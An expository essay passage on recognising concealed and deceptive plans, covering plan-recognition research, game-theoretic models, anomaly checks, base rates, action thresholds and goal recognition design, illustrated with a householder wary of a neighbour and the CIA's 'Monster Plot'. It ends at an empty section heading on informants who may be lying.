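An actor who can hide a step often can't hide its effects. A country may be able to build a nuclear device in secret, but a test is hard to conceal. Geib and Goldman (2001), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition for Hostile Agents*, used this idea to extend the model of Goldman and colleagues, in which each action an actor takes makes others possible. Their example is an intruder in a computer network. To steal data, he scans the system for weaknesses, breaks in, gains full control, exports the data and cleans up by deleting the system's event logs. To vandalise a web page, he scans,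 breaks in, alters the page and cleans up.

Their program looks for two signs of a hidden step. One is an action that appears without the actions that must come before it. For example, an intruder who has gained full control must already have scanned the system and broken in, even if nobody saw him do so. The other is an effect without a visible cause, such as missing logs, which someone must have deleted.

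Suppose the program observes only a break-in and then the deleted logs, and assumes that the intruder has hidden at most three steps. The scan and the clean-up must be two of them. There may also be a third, which could be one of several actions at different points in the sequence. Including the case with no third hidden step, there are nine possible histories.

| Third hidden step | Possible histories | What they fit |
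|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | Theft or vandalism |
| A second scan | 4 | Two goals at once |
| Gaining full control | 2 | Theft |
| Altering a web page | 2 | Vandalism |

The program rates theft and vandalism as equally likely. It has recovered two steps that the intruder hid, but they don't distinguish between the two aims, because both thieves and vandals hide what they did. The steps do help the defender decide where to look next, since an altered page would show that the aim was vandalism.

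The program's inferences depend heavily on the limit on hidden steps. If the limit is two and the program detects a break-in, it infers that no data can have left yet, because exporting data is the fourth step of the theft. That inference is unsafe if the intruder can hide more than two steps. Geib and Goldman suggested raising the limit gradually or replacing it with probabilities. They also noted that some steps are easier to hide than others, and that the model could include each action's chance of going unnoticed.

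Their program also treats every report as true. They recognised that this is risky with a hostile actor, and gave the example of a report that enemy troops are massing somewhere. Their remedy was a standard model of noisy reports. That would handle a faulty sensor, whose errors don't favour the enemy's plan, but not an enemy who plants reports chosen to help that plan.

The householder can reason in the same way. If she lends the neighbour her key for an afternoon and it comes back with fresh metal filings in its grooves, she can infer that he probably had it copied, but she still has to work out why.

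### Treating the contest as a game

In *Game-theoretic Approach to Adversarial Plan Recognition* (2012), Lisý, Píbil and colleagues objected that earlier work on hostile actors treated missing steps as if they were missing by accident. But an actor who wants to avoid detection will prefer plans that are hard to detect.

Lisý and colleagues illustrate the difference with three plans, A, B and C, which are worth 9, 9 and 7 to the actor. The observations give the plans probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. A recogniser that considers only the observations chooses C. So does one that multiplies each probability by the plan's value, because the products are 1.8, 2.7 and 3.5. But a fully rational actor would never choose a plan worth 7 when he could have one worth 9. They therefore rule out C and choose B.

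That step is only as reliable as the observer's knowledge of what the actor wants. If C is really worth 10 to him, she has rejected the right answer even though the observations favoured it. The neighbour may care more about the householder's address than her silver, and she would have no reason to know that.

In their full model, the actor and the observer play a *zero-sum game*, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. At each turn, the actor takes a step and the observer chooses how to set her sensors. The actor's final payoff is the value of his plan divided by one more than the number of steps she identified correctly. A plan worth 86 therefore gives him 43 if she identifies one step, and about 29 if she identifies two.

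The solution is a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies in which neither side could do better by changing only its own strategy. Both sides usually have to act partly at random. If one plan were always best for the actor, the observer could predict it before seeing anything. If the observer always used the same sensor setting, the actor could choose steps that the setting tends to miss.

Lisý and colleagues tested a program that solves the game approximately, using a simulated network attack with 12 kinds of action and more than 150,000 possible plans. The defender had three sensor settings, none of which identified any action correctly more than 90% of the time. They ran the program 200 times on each of five plans. It ranked the attacker's plan first in 38.6% of runs, and the plan's median rank was fifth. By the game's own measure, the program did much better than a defender who kept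 to one setting or chose settings at random. It did worst on the plan that a rational attacker was least likely to choose.

These are good results for so many plans, but the conditions were favourable. The program generated the five plans by calculating what a rational attacker would do, and both sides knew the rules and payoffs. Even so, it usually ranked the wrong plan first. An observer can't expect to identify the plan reliably against an opponent who randomises well.

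The observer can secure a minimum result without identifying the actor's plan. In *Deceptive Path Planning: A Bayesian Game Approach*, Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues (2025) study a defender who must divide her resources between two places while an attacker moves towards one of them. Suppose both places on the grid are now worth robbing. At each step the observer can send one guard to either place, but she can't move a guard afterwards. If she knew the actor was going to the right-hand place, she would send every guard there, and he would take the shortest route and meet 10 guards.

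Without knowing this, she can send a guard to the right-hand place whenever the actor gets closer to it than he has been before, and to the left-hand place otherwise. An actor heading for the right-hand place has to make 10 steps of new progress towards it, however much he wanders, so he still meets 10 guards. Rostobaya and colleagues prove that a rule of this kind always protects the likelier target at least this well, and that it is the defender's part of an equilibrium.

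This protection leaves the other place with fewer guards. An actor who walks straight up and then turns left meets only 4. If the two places are equally likely targets, the observer can secretly toss a coin at the start to decide which one to favour. Each place then gets at least 7 guards on average, whatever route the actor takes. The observer still does not know where he is going, and the rule protects only the places on her list.

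### When the observer sees everything

An observer can also be wrong about steps that she saw. People miss, misremember and misjudge events, whereas most goal recognition programs record every visible event exactly and give it the right weight. *Extended Goal Recognition* (Masters, Kirley and Smith, 2021) describes a recogniser built with some of these human weaknesses to predict what a person watching would believe, whether or not it is true. An observer who does not want to be fooled can use those weaknesses as a list of ways her own account of events can go wrong.

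The recogniser has limited attention, so when several things happen at once, it records only one. It favours events that are striking or that make sense as a step towards a goal it is already considering. Its memories fade, and once it has forgotten the actor's starting point, it measures his progress from the earliest step it remembers. It also has a form of *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. It uses each conclusion as the prior for the next, and becomes more confident whenever the actor does what it expected.

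In one example, an actor zigzags between two of three goals and ends up at the third. An ordinary recogniser changes its top-ranked goal at every turn, and when he arrives, it ranks the true goal first with a probability of 0.49. The extended recogniser settles on the goal he seemed to approach first. When he is standing on the true goal, it gives that goal a probability of 0.045 and the false one 0.955, although every position was visible.

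Part of this error comes from counting the same evidence repeatedly. Each new score covers the whole remembered route, so multiplying it by the previous conclusion counts the early steps again. Suppose the actor on the grid walks six steps up and two towards the harmless goal, then turns round and heads for the harmful one. When he is two steps away from it, the score based on his location gives the harmful goal a probability of 98%. An observer who multiplies this score by her last conclusion at every step still gives the harmless goal 88%. She can avoid this by going back to her original priors and scoring the whole record once.

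Stage magic shows how strongly expectations can affect what people think they see. In a companion paper subtitled *Lessons from Magic*, Masters, Smith and Kirley (2021) describe the vanishing ball. A magician throws a ball into the air and catches it twice, then makes the same movement a third time but keeps the ball in his hand. Most people say they saw it leave his hand. They knew they were watching a magician and expected a trick, but this general suspicion did not help them, because they needed to doubt the third throw in particular and the first two had given them no reason to.

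There is less evidence for the model as a whole than for the weaknesses it copies. Masters and colleagues worked through a board game in which one player secretly links two points and the other guesses which. After two turns, an ordinary recogniser ranked the true link first, at 0.21, while the extended one gave a false link 0.30 and the true link 0.16. They had not yet compared the model's predictions with what people believe. They cite an experiment by Vered and colleagues in which people ruled out goals too quickly, committed too early and stuck to their choice too long.

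An observer can make up for some of these weaknesses by keeping a dated record. It should include actions that had an obvious excuse, because people tend to forget an action once its apparent purpose is complete. If the neighbour borrowed the garage key in April to return a ladder, the householder may not think of it in July, when the neighbour offers to keep the front door key.

### Noticing a deceiver she cannot model

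A perfect record does not help an observer who can't imagine what the deceiver is doing. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in terms of levels of reasoning. An agent at the lowest level reacts to events without modelling anyone, and an agent at each higher level models others as reasoning one level below it. Bruce's strings of letters for the fox and the rooster describe the same kind of nesting.

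In this framework, agents can model only those below their own level. To model someone above her, an observer would need a complete model of a mind that already contains a complete model of hers. She therefore never considers the possibility of a deceiver one level above her.

Alon and colleagues demonstrate this with a game of 12 rounds between two simulated players. In each round, a sender divides one unit of money and the receiver accepts or rejects the offer. If she rejects it, neither gets anything. The receiver thinks that the sender either makes offers at random or wants to keep at least a certain share. Rejecting low offers can push the second kind of sender to offer more, but it has no effect on a random one. A sender who reasons one level above her understands this. He opens with a fairly generous offer, which convinces her that he is random, and then offers little. She still believes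 he is random, because a random sender is as likely to produce one series of offers as any other, so she accepts. On average, the deceptive senders kept 40% to 70% more than she expected.

The receiver can't work out what this sender is doing, but she can notice that the results don't fit a random sender. To do this, she applies a two-part anomaly check to every kind of sender on her list.

- **Typical behaviour.** She simulates 200 series of offers from that kind of sender and measures how far a standard file-compression program can shrink each one. A repetitive series shrinks more than a varied one. If the real offers shrink much more or much less than the simulated ones, they are not typical of that sender.
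- **Expected reward.** She simulates how much she would have earned from that kind of sender by now, and checks whether her actual earnings fall within the normal range.

She permanently rules out any sender type that fails either part. When no type is left, she concludes that the sender is outside her model and stops acting on her beliefs about him. In this game, she then rejects every offer, which costs her money too but gives a deceiver who can predict it a reason not to provoke it. In a zero-sum game, she instead chooses the action whose worst possible result is least bad.

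With the check in place, the sender still pretended to be random, but he had to vary his offers and make some higher ones to avoid triggering it. With one pair of settings, the ratio of his earnings to hers fell by more than 40%. Against a sender willing to keep only a small share, the best settings raised her average from 0.1 to about 0.2 per round. Against a greedier sender, she usually earned less than 0.1 because the check ended the exchange early, though he also lost heavily.

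Alon and colleagues also tried a zero-sum game in which a bluffing player faced an opponent one level higher. Without the check, the opponent saw through the bluff and won 2 points a round. With the check, the bluffer noticed that the opponent's moves were not typical and switched to the safe action, which brought both players' results to zero.

The check also raised many false alarms. When the sender was random, even the most lenient settings wrongly ended nearly half of the games, and the strictest ended almost all of them. The receiver's average fell from an expected 0.5 to about 0.4 at best. An alarm is therefore weak evidence of deception. With a false alarm rate of one half, it would only double the odds of deception, even if the check caught every deceiver.

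Like wasted effort, an anomaly doesn't show whether the actor is deceiving anyone. A deceiver who imitates honest behaviour closely enough will pass the check. But he usually has to depart from it at some point to gain anything, and the reward part of the check tests for the resulting loss. The householder could make a similar check on her neighbour. If he has her holiday dates, her key and the name of her alarm company, and has given her only offers, the exchange differs from most friendships.

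Alon and colleagues suggest that an oversensitive check of this kind could help explain paranoia. A person could become paranoid by treating too many ordinary departures from expectation as signs of an enemy, even without elaborate theories about other minds.

### When suspicion can explain anything

An observer who knows that actors choose steps for their appearance can explain any step as part of a deception. If the neighbour asks about the alarm, she can say he is gathering information, and if he never mentions it, she can say he is being careful. Each explanation is reasonable alone, but she can't count both asking and not asking as evidence of burglary, because if burglars are more likely than other people to ask, they must be less likely not to ask.

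Suppose that 20% of helpful neighbours would ask about the alarm, and 80% of unguarded burglars would. The householder then allows for burglars who avoid the subject so as not to arouse suspicion, and then for burglars who know that silence might also look suspicious and so ask exactly as often as honest people do. She has no idea how common each type of burglar is, so she assumes the three types are equally common.

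| Burglars she allows for | Burglars who ask | Odds of burglary if he asks | Odds of burglary if he doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguarded | 80% | Multiplied by 4 | Multiplied by 0.25 |
| Unguarded or silent | 40% | Multiplied by 2 | Multiplied by 0.75 |
| Unguarded, silent or imitating | 33% | Multiplied by 1.7 | Multiplied by 0.83 |

Each new level of suspicion makes both results less informative. If all burglars were perfect imitators, nothing the neighbour did before the burglary would move the observer from her prior. Thinking more deeply about what he might be planning gives her no reason to think burglary more likely.

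The United States Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) lost sight of this in the 1960s, according to a highly critical internal review it released in 2019. Yuri Nosenko, a defector from the KGB, the Soviet security service, had proposed that the Americans try to recruit two of his friends, the Soviet diplomats Vladimir Suslov and Vasiliy Vakhrushev. Several senior CIA officers believed that Nosenko was part of a huge Soviet deception, which others in the agency came to call the "Monster Plot".

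The CIA had reliable, independent information that both diplomats might be open to recruitment, which would normally have supported Nosenko's suggestion. But a 1964 memorandum took other sources' mentions of Suslov as support for the suspicion that the KGB was offering him. That inference held only if other sources mentioned planted recruits more often than real ones. If they mentioned both equally often, their mentions of Suslov had a likelihood ratio of 1 and supported neither view.

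The theory also ruled out the usual way of checking it. Intelligence officers judge a source by whether independent sources agree with him. If any source might be serving the same Soviet plan, there were, in the words of the CIA review, "by definition no longer any valid independent sources". The officers called one of their techniques "mirror reading". The reviewers found no definition in the thousands of pages they searched, but thought the term might originally have meant taking a defector's statements to mean their opposite.

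Believing the opposite of a statement is no safer than believing the statement. *Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems* (Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues, 2019) includes a hearer who believes the opposite of whatever a distrusted speaker tells him. A speaker who knows about the distrust can still control what this hearer believes. If a statement is worthless as evidence, the hearer should keep the odds he had before hearing it.

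### Keeping a suspicion testable

The observer should still consider deception before she has evidence of it. *Improving Intelligence Analysis*, a checklist for analysts, recommends including deception among the initial hypotheses where it is plausible, and not dropping a reasonable hypothesis at that stage merely because nothing yet supports it. This is consistent with the lesson of the Monster Plot, because a hypothesis can stay on the list at a low probability until the evidence warrants changing that probability.

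To test her hypothesis, the householder could write down beforehand how likely a burglar and a helpful neighbour would each be to ask about the alarm, and then accept how the result changes the odds. If she later decides that a clever burglar would have kept quiet, she has changed the hypothesis, and must also give less weight to any earlier question she counted as evidence of a burglar.

The hypothesis should state what the actor stands to gain and roughly when, as in "He means to burgle the house while we are away in August". A hypothesis as vague as "He is planning something" can't be tested, because it is consistent with any number of uneventful years. Suppose that 90% of burglars in his position would act during the holiday. If the family comes home and nothing is missing, the odds that he had the August plan fall to about a tenth of what they were. If the observer then changes the predicted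 date to Christmas, she should start from the reduced odds.

She should also limit how many people the plot can include. A plot that includes the neighbour might include a friend who vouches for him. If it also has to include the letting agent, the plumber and the police, it needs so many people that its prior probability should be very small. The officers who believed in the Monster Plot set no such limit, so no confirmation could count in a source's favour.

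Other people need to be able to check the reasoning. The CIA review found that the agency had no written criteria for deciding whether a Soviet defector was genuine. James Angleton, its head of counterintelligence and the most influential believer in the plot, never had his staff write a complete, documented report on the supposed threat. After he left, others could analyse his staff's information, and it consistently failed to support his central claims. If the agency had written down its criteria, it could also have applied them to defectors already known to be honest and counted how many failed, as Alon and colleagues did with the random sender.

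The observer loses some tests once she protects herself. If the householder changes her locks before the holiday, she can infer much less from an undisturbed house, because a burglar may have found that his key no longer worked and gone home. The CIA had the same difficulty with the people it discouraged. The reviewers answered "Nobody knows" when they asked how many more Soviet agents and defectors it might have gained by treating them differently.

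## Deciding when the evidence is enough to act

Changing the locks would spoil the householder's test of her neighbour, but she could lose the silver if she waits for the result. She has to decide before the holiday, even though she may never be sure what he is planning. Her decision depends on how bad each possible mistake would be as well as how likely burglary is, so she can sensibly change the locks while believing that he is probably just being helpful.

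### The action threshold

Suppose that she can either act or do nothing. If she acts and the man is honest, she pays the cost of a false alarm, *F*. If she does nothing and he is a burglar, she pays the cost of a miss, *M*. The other two outcomes cost her nothing. If *p* is the probability of the harmful plan, acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*, and doing nothing has an expected cost of *pM*. Acting is therefore cheaper when

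*pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*,

which rearranges to

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If unnecessary new locks cost 1 unit of money and trouble and a burglary costs 20, the threshold for acting is a probability of 1/21, or 4.8%. With the same costs, an observer of the grid should send someone to check at the seventh step, when the probability of a harmful goal with a prior of 1 in 100 reaches 7%. The actor is still about 13 times as likely to be harmless as harmful. An observer who waits until a harmful goal is more likely than a harmless one treats a false alarm and a miss as equally bad.

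*M* should include only the loss that acting would prevent. If new locks would stop half of burglars, *M* falls to 10 and the threshold rises to 9%. *F* should include the harm to honest people who are wrongly suspected. An airport guard who ignores how much he inconveniences the passengers he stops will set his threshold too low.

Doctors face the same choice when they are unsure of a diagnosis. *The threshold model revisited* describes Pauker and Kassirer's rule for finding the probability of disease at which treating and not treating have equal expected value. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the example of a doctor who may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but would want to be almost certain of lung cancer before starting chemotherapy, because the treatment is so toxic.

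### Ranking plans by their cost to the observer

Most plan recognition programs rank plans by probability and leave users to weigh the consequences. Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka argue in *Keyhole Adversarial Plan Recognition for Recognition of Suspicious and Anomalous Behavior* that this works poorly for hostile plans because they are rare and usually rank low. An observer who ignores all low-ranked plans will miss the dangerous ones, but taking every one seriously will raise many false alarms.

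Their system has two parts. The first compares the observed steps with a library of known plans, and reports an anomaly if none of them fits. It doesn't calculate probabilities, which makes it fast. If some plans do fit, the second part multiplies the probability of each by the harm it would do to the observer. It reports suspicious behaviour if the highest result reaches a threshold.

In one example, a camera shows an airport passenger bending down, but not whether she is putting down a suitcase or picking one up. Picking one up has a probability of 0.6 and does the observer no harm. Putting one down has a probability of 0.4 and a harm of 10, because she may leave the suitcase behind, so its expected harm is 4. The system ranks putting one down first, although it is less probable.

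The ranking alone would be a poor guide to action. When the innocent plan does no harm, any harmful plan ranks above it, even one with a probability of one in a million. The threshold on expected cost prevents the system from raising an alarm every time someone bends down. An earlier program for simulated air combat had no such protection. When an enemy pilot's turn could mean that he was either fleeing or firing a missile, the program always assumed he was firing, however unlikely that was.

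Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka tested the anomaly detector on paths taken from surveillance videos of people walking. They made 100 versions of each path by adding random errors like those of a good camera tracker. The detector learned one path as normal and had to flag walkers who curved away from it or turned back. With an allowed margin of 11 to 15 centimetres around the normal path, it flagged every abnormal walk and no normal ones.

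These perfect scores don't measure whether the alarms came at the right time. With the narrower margins, the detector often flagged a walker before he had done anything unusual, so it was right by accident. Timing was best with a margin of 16 centimetres, where 1% of alarms came too early and 1% too late.

The detector raised false alarms on an average of 2.4% of 164 normal tracks from a commercial camera system. It also caught the only two abnormal tracks in these tests, a person who turned back and another who stood still for a long time. Two tracks are too few to show how often it would miss an abnormal one.

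To test the second part, Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka simulated 100 drivers who zigzagged between two lanes and 100 who drove straight. The sensor reported the wrong lane 10% of the time. A single lane change is not suspicious, so the program added up the expected harm from each driver's moves over 20 observations. With a threshold of 50, it flagged all the zigzagging drivers and 1% of the safe ones. A lower threshold would have flagged more safe drivers, and a higher one would have missed some dangerous ones.

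Both parts assume keyhole recognition. Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka acknowledge that an actor who knows he is being watched may only be pretending to be harmless, which makes it hard to rule out any plan. The anomaly detector would not flag the man at the fence, since good neighbours do everything he has done. The cost ranking could still flag him, but only if someone had included burglary in the plan library and given it a reasonable probability and cost.

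### When deception is rare

A test with low error rates can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that 1 case in 1,000 is deceptive, and that a test flags 90% of deceptive cases and 5% of honest ones.

| | Deceptive | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |
| Flagged cases | 90 | 4,995 | 5,085 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 flagged cases (1.8%) are deceptive. A flag multiplies the odds of deception by 18, but the odds started at 999 to 1 against. The test classifies 95% of all cases correctly, which is less than the 99.9% that a test would get right by never flagging anyone.

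If each false alarm causes a loss of 1 and each missed deception a loss of 20, acting on every flag would be worse than ignoring the test. The false alarms would cause a loss of 4,995, and the deceptions prevented would save only 1,800. To break even, the test could flag at most 1.8% of honest cases. Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka's detector has a false alarm rate of 2.4%. If 1 track in 1,000 were abnormal and the detector caught every one, about 4% of its alarms would be correct, just below the 4.8% needed to justify acting.

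Twitchell and Fuller (2019), in *Advancing the Assessment of Automated Deception Detection Systems*, criticise research on screening systems for leaving out the base rate and the costs of errors, which they argue makes the systems look more accurate and useful than they are where malicious intent is rare. In a laboratory study in which half the participants lie, 95% of the people flagged by the test in the table would be liars. At an airport, where liars are rare, the share would be far lower, even with the same error rates.

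The test is more useful when the observer uses it only on people who already look suspicious. If other evidence has narrowed the suspects to a group in which 1 person in 50 is deceptive, 27% of those flagged will be deceptive. This assumes that the test does not just respond to whatever made those people look suspicious, such as nervousness.

### Checking before acting

Besides changing the locks or doing nothing, the householder can watch for longer, ask the neighbour a question, or check something he has told her. None of these stops a burglary, so they are worth the trouble only if the result could change what she does next.

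Suppose that she can check part of his story by telephoning the letting agent, at a cost of 0.1. She expects the answer to count against 80% of burglars and 10% of honest neighbours, and she will change the locks only if it does. The expected cost of checking first is then

0.1 + (0.2 × 20 × *p*) + (0.1 × 1 × (1 − *p*)).

The three terms are the costs of the call, burglars who pass the check, and honest neighbours who fail it. The expected cost is 20*p* for doing nothing and 1 − *p* for changing the locks at once. The choice with the lowest expected cost depends on how probable burglary is before the call.

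| Probability of burglary | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|
| Below 1.2% | Do nothing |
| 1.2% to 16% | Telephone, and change the locks if the answer is bad |
| Above 16% | Change the locks at once |

Being able to check gives her reason to act at a much lower probability, but also to wait for stronger evidence before changing the locks. In the earlier example, the probability of deception after a flag was 1.8%, which is high enough to justify a call but too low to justify new locks. Medicine has a similar range of probabilities in which testing is best. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* defines the treatment threshold as the probability at which a doctor would be equally willing to test or to treat.

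The range depends on how informative the check is and whether there is time for it. If the family leaves tonight and the agent's office is closed, the householder again has only two choices, and the threshold is 4.8%. Watching for longer may take almost no effort, but it leaves less time to prevent the harm. Questioning the neighbour is quick, but it may warn him that she is suspicious and let him prepare a better story.

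Research on goal recognition has only recently given the observer such choices. *Active Goal Recognition* (2019) notes that existing methods assumed an observer who watched continuously without using any resources and had nothing else to do. In the active version of the problem, the observer decides where to look. *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* adds a probability for each goal, so the observer can gather information where she is most uncertain.

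### Changing the setting so that plans part earlier

An observer can also arrange a setting in advance so that people with different goals have to behave differently sooner. Keren, Gal and Karpas named this *goal recognition design* in 2014. They judge a setting by its worst-case distinctiveness, the most steps an actor can take before his goal is clear.

*Goal Recognition Design in Deterministic Environments* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2019) describes an airport hall with one entrance, domestic gates at the far left and international gates at the far right. A passenger taking a shortest route to either can walk four steps straight ahead before turning, so the worst-case distinctiveness is 4. A barrier directly in front of the entrance reduces this to 0 by forcing everyone to turn left or right immediately. Nobody has to walk further, because each gate also has a shortest route that starts with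 a turn.

A barrier directly above the start of the two-goal grid would have the same effect, reducing the worst-case distinctiveness from 6 to 0. An efficient actor with the harmful goal would have to step right immediately. After that first step, instead of after the seventh, the observer would reach the 7% threshold that justifies a check, and would have nine steps left to make it.

The barrier works less well if actors will take a longer route. When passengers in the airport hall may walk up to two extra steps, the worst-case distinctiveness rises to 6, and the single barrier does not reduce it. Keren and colleagues need three barriers to bring it back to 0. A deceiver has a motive to take those extra steps, and on the grid he could step left first and double back later.

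In *Game-theoretic Goal Recognition Models with Applications to Security Domains*, Ang, Chan and colleagues therefore reject worst-case distinctiveness as a measure for actors who take the observer into account when planning. They model the contest as a game in which a defender chooses one target to guard at each step and scores 10 whenever she guards the one the attacker is heading for. In a small example with two targets, her expected score was 30.0. It rose to 43.3 when she could also impose a penalty of 10 for using each of three paths she chose. Some of that gain may come from the penalties themselves and from any extra steps the attacker takes to avoid them, rather than from recognising the target sooner.

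A designer must also decide which goals matter most. Keren, Gal and Karpas, in a survey also titled *Goal Recognition Design*, describe a measure that weights each goal by its prior probability instead of considering only the worst case. That would suit a shop that wants to help most customers quickly, but it would be less useful to a householder, because a plan as rare as burglary would hardly affect the result. She would also need to weight each plan by the harm it would do.

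The observer can also make changes after the actor has started. *Active Goal Recognition Design* (Gall, Ruml and Keren, 2021) studies settings in which the observer's changes alternate with the actor's steps. *Active Inference via Incentive Design* (2025) considers changing the actor's rewards so that different types of actor behave differently. For example, when the neighbour asks for a key, the householder could offer him the number of a plumber who has one. This would meet an honest neighbour's need but would not help a burglar.

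### What redesign costs honest people

Keren and colleagues usually require that the shortest route to every goal be no longer after a redesign than before. This protects honest people from detours, but it limits what the designer can achieve. In tests with up to four changes and efficient, fully visible actors, redesign reduced the worst-case distinctiveness in 82% of grid navigation problems. The average reduction was 1.3 steps, from a starting average of about 10. In a set of computer intrusion problems, removing actions or forcing them into a set order had no effect. When some of the intruder's actions were invisible, adding sensors helped in 71% of these problems, without taking any options away from honest users.

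Removing possible plans to make people's goals easier to recognize takes away choices, even when nobody's shortest route gets longer. *Plan Recognition Design* (Mirsky, Stern and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of a simplified football player who defends by running and then blocking. He can attack by running and kicking, in any order, or by blocking and then kicking. If he starts with a run, an observer can't tell whether he is attacking or defending. Removing the run-and-kick attack would make his first action reveal his goal, but it would leave him only one way to attack.

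Honest people also don't always take the shortest route, so a rule that protects only that route may still inconvenience them. Kasumba, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents*, had 200 people navigate small grids. A model that assumed shortest routes predicted 71% of their moves in the test data, while a model trained on other participants' moves predicted 84%. The researchers then used the trained model to redesign 30 grids and had another 200 people play on either original or redesigned grids. Players' goals were easier to infer on the grids redesigned with that model. Kasumba and colleagues warn that better models of human behaviour could also serve unethical surveillance, since a setting that reveals a burglar's goal early does the same for everyone else's.

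The householder's alternative of leaving the spare key with a friend also has a drawback. If the friend lives half an hour away and a pipe bursts, the house will flood for half an hour while an honest neighbour stands outside.

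## How well people infer concealed plans

An ideal householder would list her neighbour's possible plans, judge how well each one explained his actions, and act once burglary became probable enough. Real observers rarely have the probabilities this requires or the time to work through them. Researchers have tested how people handle parts of the task, using cases that involve thieves who leave crumbs, robots that may be saboteurs, informants who may be lying, and companies that have falsified their accounts.

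### Thieves and detectives

Teo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Leave a trace*, studied both sides of a small theft. In the scenario, someone in a shared flat walks to the fridge, takes a snack and drops crumbs on the way back. In the first experiment, 100 people drew routes on floor plans of nine flats. Half planned an ordinary trip for a snack, and half planned the theft of a flatmate's snack. The second group knew that the thief wanted to avoid leaving obvious evidence but would drop crumbs at an unpredictable point on the way back.

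The thieves' routes to the fridge were about as long as the honest ones, but their routes back were about two steps longer. Many wandered around the kitchen, hoping the crumbs would fall somewhere that didn't incriminate them. They lengthened only the trip back, which could leave evidence, so they were evidently thinking about what a detective would find.

In the second experiment, another 100 people played detective. Each saw floor plans with two residents in their rooms and a pile of crumbs, and used a sliding scale, with 50 points on either side of "uncertain", to mark which resident had probably taken the snack. The researchers told half of them that the culprit was a thief who had tried not to leave incriminating evidence. These detectives had also practised by planning six thefts themselves. Their answers were about 10 points closer to "uncertain" than the other detectives' answers.

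More doubt is the right response to thieves who scatter their crumbs, but people can become more doubtful without working out where a thief would walk. Teo and colleagues therefore compared people's answers with a model of nested reasoning, in which the detective imagines a thief who is imagining a naive detective. They also tested a simple rule based on four distances, from each resident to the fridge and to the crumbs. They scored both on a measure that penalises poor fit and extra parameters, so lower scores are better. For unwarned detectives, the two scored almost the same, at 206 for nested reasoning and 207 for the distance rule. For warned detectives, who had the most reason to consider the thief's thinking, the distance rule did better, at 185 compared with 203.

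This is only moderate evidence that the warned detectives did not reason about the thief. Both models' predictions correlated with the detectives' average answers at 0.93 or above, so the models mostly agreed. Teo and colleagues suggest using layouts in which closeness to the crumbs is less informative, and giving detectives more to gain from being right. The experiment also doesn't measure how often detectives catch thieves, because the researchers chose the crumb positions to produce a range of confident and doubtful answers and did not score the answers as right or wrong.

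### Watching an actor who may be dangerous

Unlike Teo's detectives, who saw only a trace, an observer can often watch an actor's steps as he takes them. In a 2026 experiment by Masters and colleagues, 30 people each watched 15 videos of simulated agents in three settings. A warehouse robot might put boxes into storage or steal them. A hospital robot might go to a charging point or sabotage a scanner. In the third setting, lorries and planes delivered chemicals, which could make explosives if one of each kind reached the same place. Viewers could press a "Suspicious" button and then a "Stop" button, or declare the agent safe.

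Masters and colleagues compared five agents. The deceptive agent went halfway to a harmful goal, walked purposefully to a random place, and then set off for the harmful goal again. It repeated this until it was within the radius of maximum probability, where the harmful goal had to rank first.

| Agent's behaviour | Share flagged as suspicious | Average steps before the flag | Average distance from a harmful goal when flagged |
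|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route to a safe goal | 23% | 14 | 14 |
| Direct route to a harmful goal | 92% | 16 | 15 |
| Loitering near a harmful goal | 87% | 22 | 15 |
| Keeping a safe goal equally likely | 85% | 24 | 11 |
| Detours to random places | 88% | 30 | 12 |

Deception delayed suspicion but seldom prevented it. Some of the delay came from detours that made the journey longer. But viewers also let the two agents that disguised their goals get about three steps closer to a harmful goal than the agent that went straight there, although the distances varied widely.

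After flagging a loiterer, viewers waited for about eight more actions before stopping it, compared with two or three for an agent taking the direct route. Masters and colleagues suggest that a deceiver could use a loiterer as a decoy while a second agent goes to the real goal.

The researchers gave the viewers a lot of help by telling them which goals were harmful, that some robots might have been tampered with, and that the agents knew someone might be watching. Four of the five behaviours also ended at a harmful goal, so a viewer who flagged every video would have been right about 80% of the time. If only 1 agent in 100 were deceptive and the rest took direct routes to safe goals, about 96% of flags would be false alarms at the same flag rates.

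Viewers flagged safe agents most readily in the delivery setting. People in preliminary tests had found the agents' actions there hard to interpret, so Masters and colleagues slowed the animations and rewrote the instructions. An observer may therefore suspect an actor partly because she doesn't understand what he is doing.

### Where a deceiver looks

People who control their movements to hide a goal may find it harder to control their eyes. Le, Singh and Miller (2021) tested whether a program could infer people's goals from their movements and gaze in *Goal Recognition for Deceptive Human Agents through Planning and Gaze*. The participants were the people being observed, so the results show how much a deceiver gives away but not how well another person would notice it.

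In the first experiment, 30 people steered a vehicle across small maps while a camera tracked their eyes. They played honestly at first, then made misleading moves, and finally used both their moves and their gaze to mislead. In the last round, they looked longer at false goals, less at the real one, and further from where they were moving. The program treated an unusually long look at a goal as a sign of pretence, so it gave that goal less weight and gave more to other places the player could have seen in peripheral vision.

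When players misled with both their moves and their gaze, a program that used only their moves gave the real goal an average probability of 40%. Adding gaze data and taking it at face value lowered this to 30%. Allowing for deceptive gaze raised it to 41%, barely better than using moves alone, although the program settled on the right goal sooner.

Gaze was much more useful in the second experiment, in which 40 people played *Ticket to Ride*, a board game about claiming railway routes between cities. Some players knew that their opponent could see where they were looking, and tried to mislead them. For these players, the program assigned an average probability of 12% to the routes they later claimed when it used only their moves, 45% when it also used their gaze but assumed no deception, and 59% when it allowed for deception.

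Le and colleagues attribute the difference to how much the players had to look at the map. A player can remember where his goal is on a small map and avoid looking at it, but on a crowded map of North America he has to keep checking the routes he wants. The same reasoning would apply to a burglar who has to study a lock before he can open it. But the program had precise measurements of where each player looked and a model linking each place to a goal, and someone talking over a fence has neither.

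### Informants who may be lying

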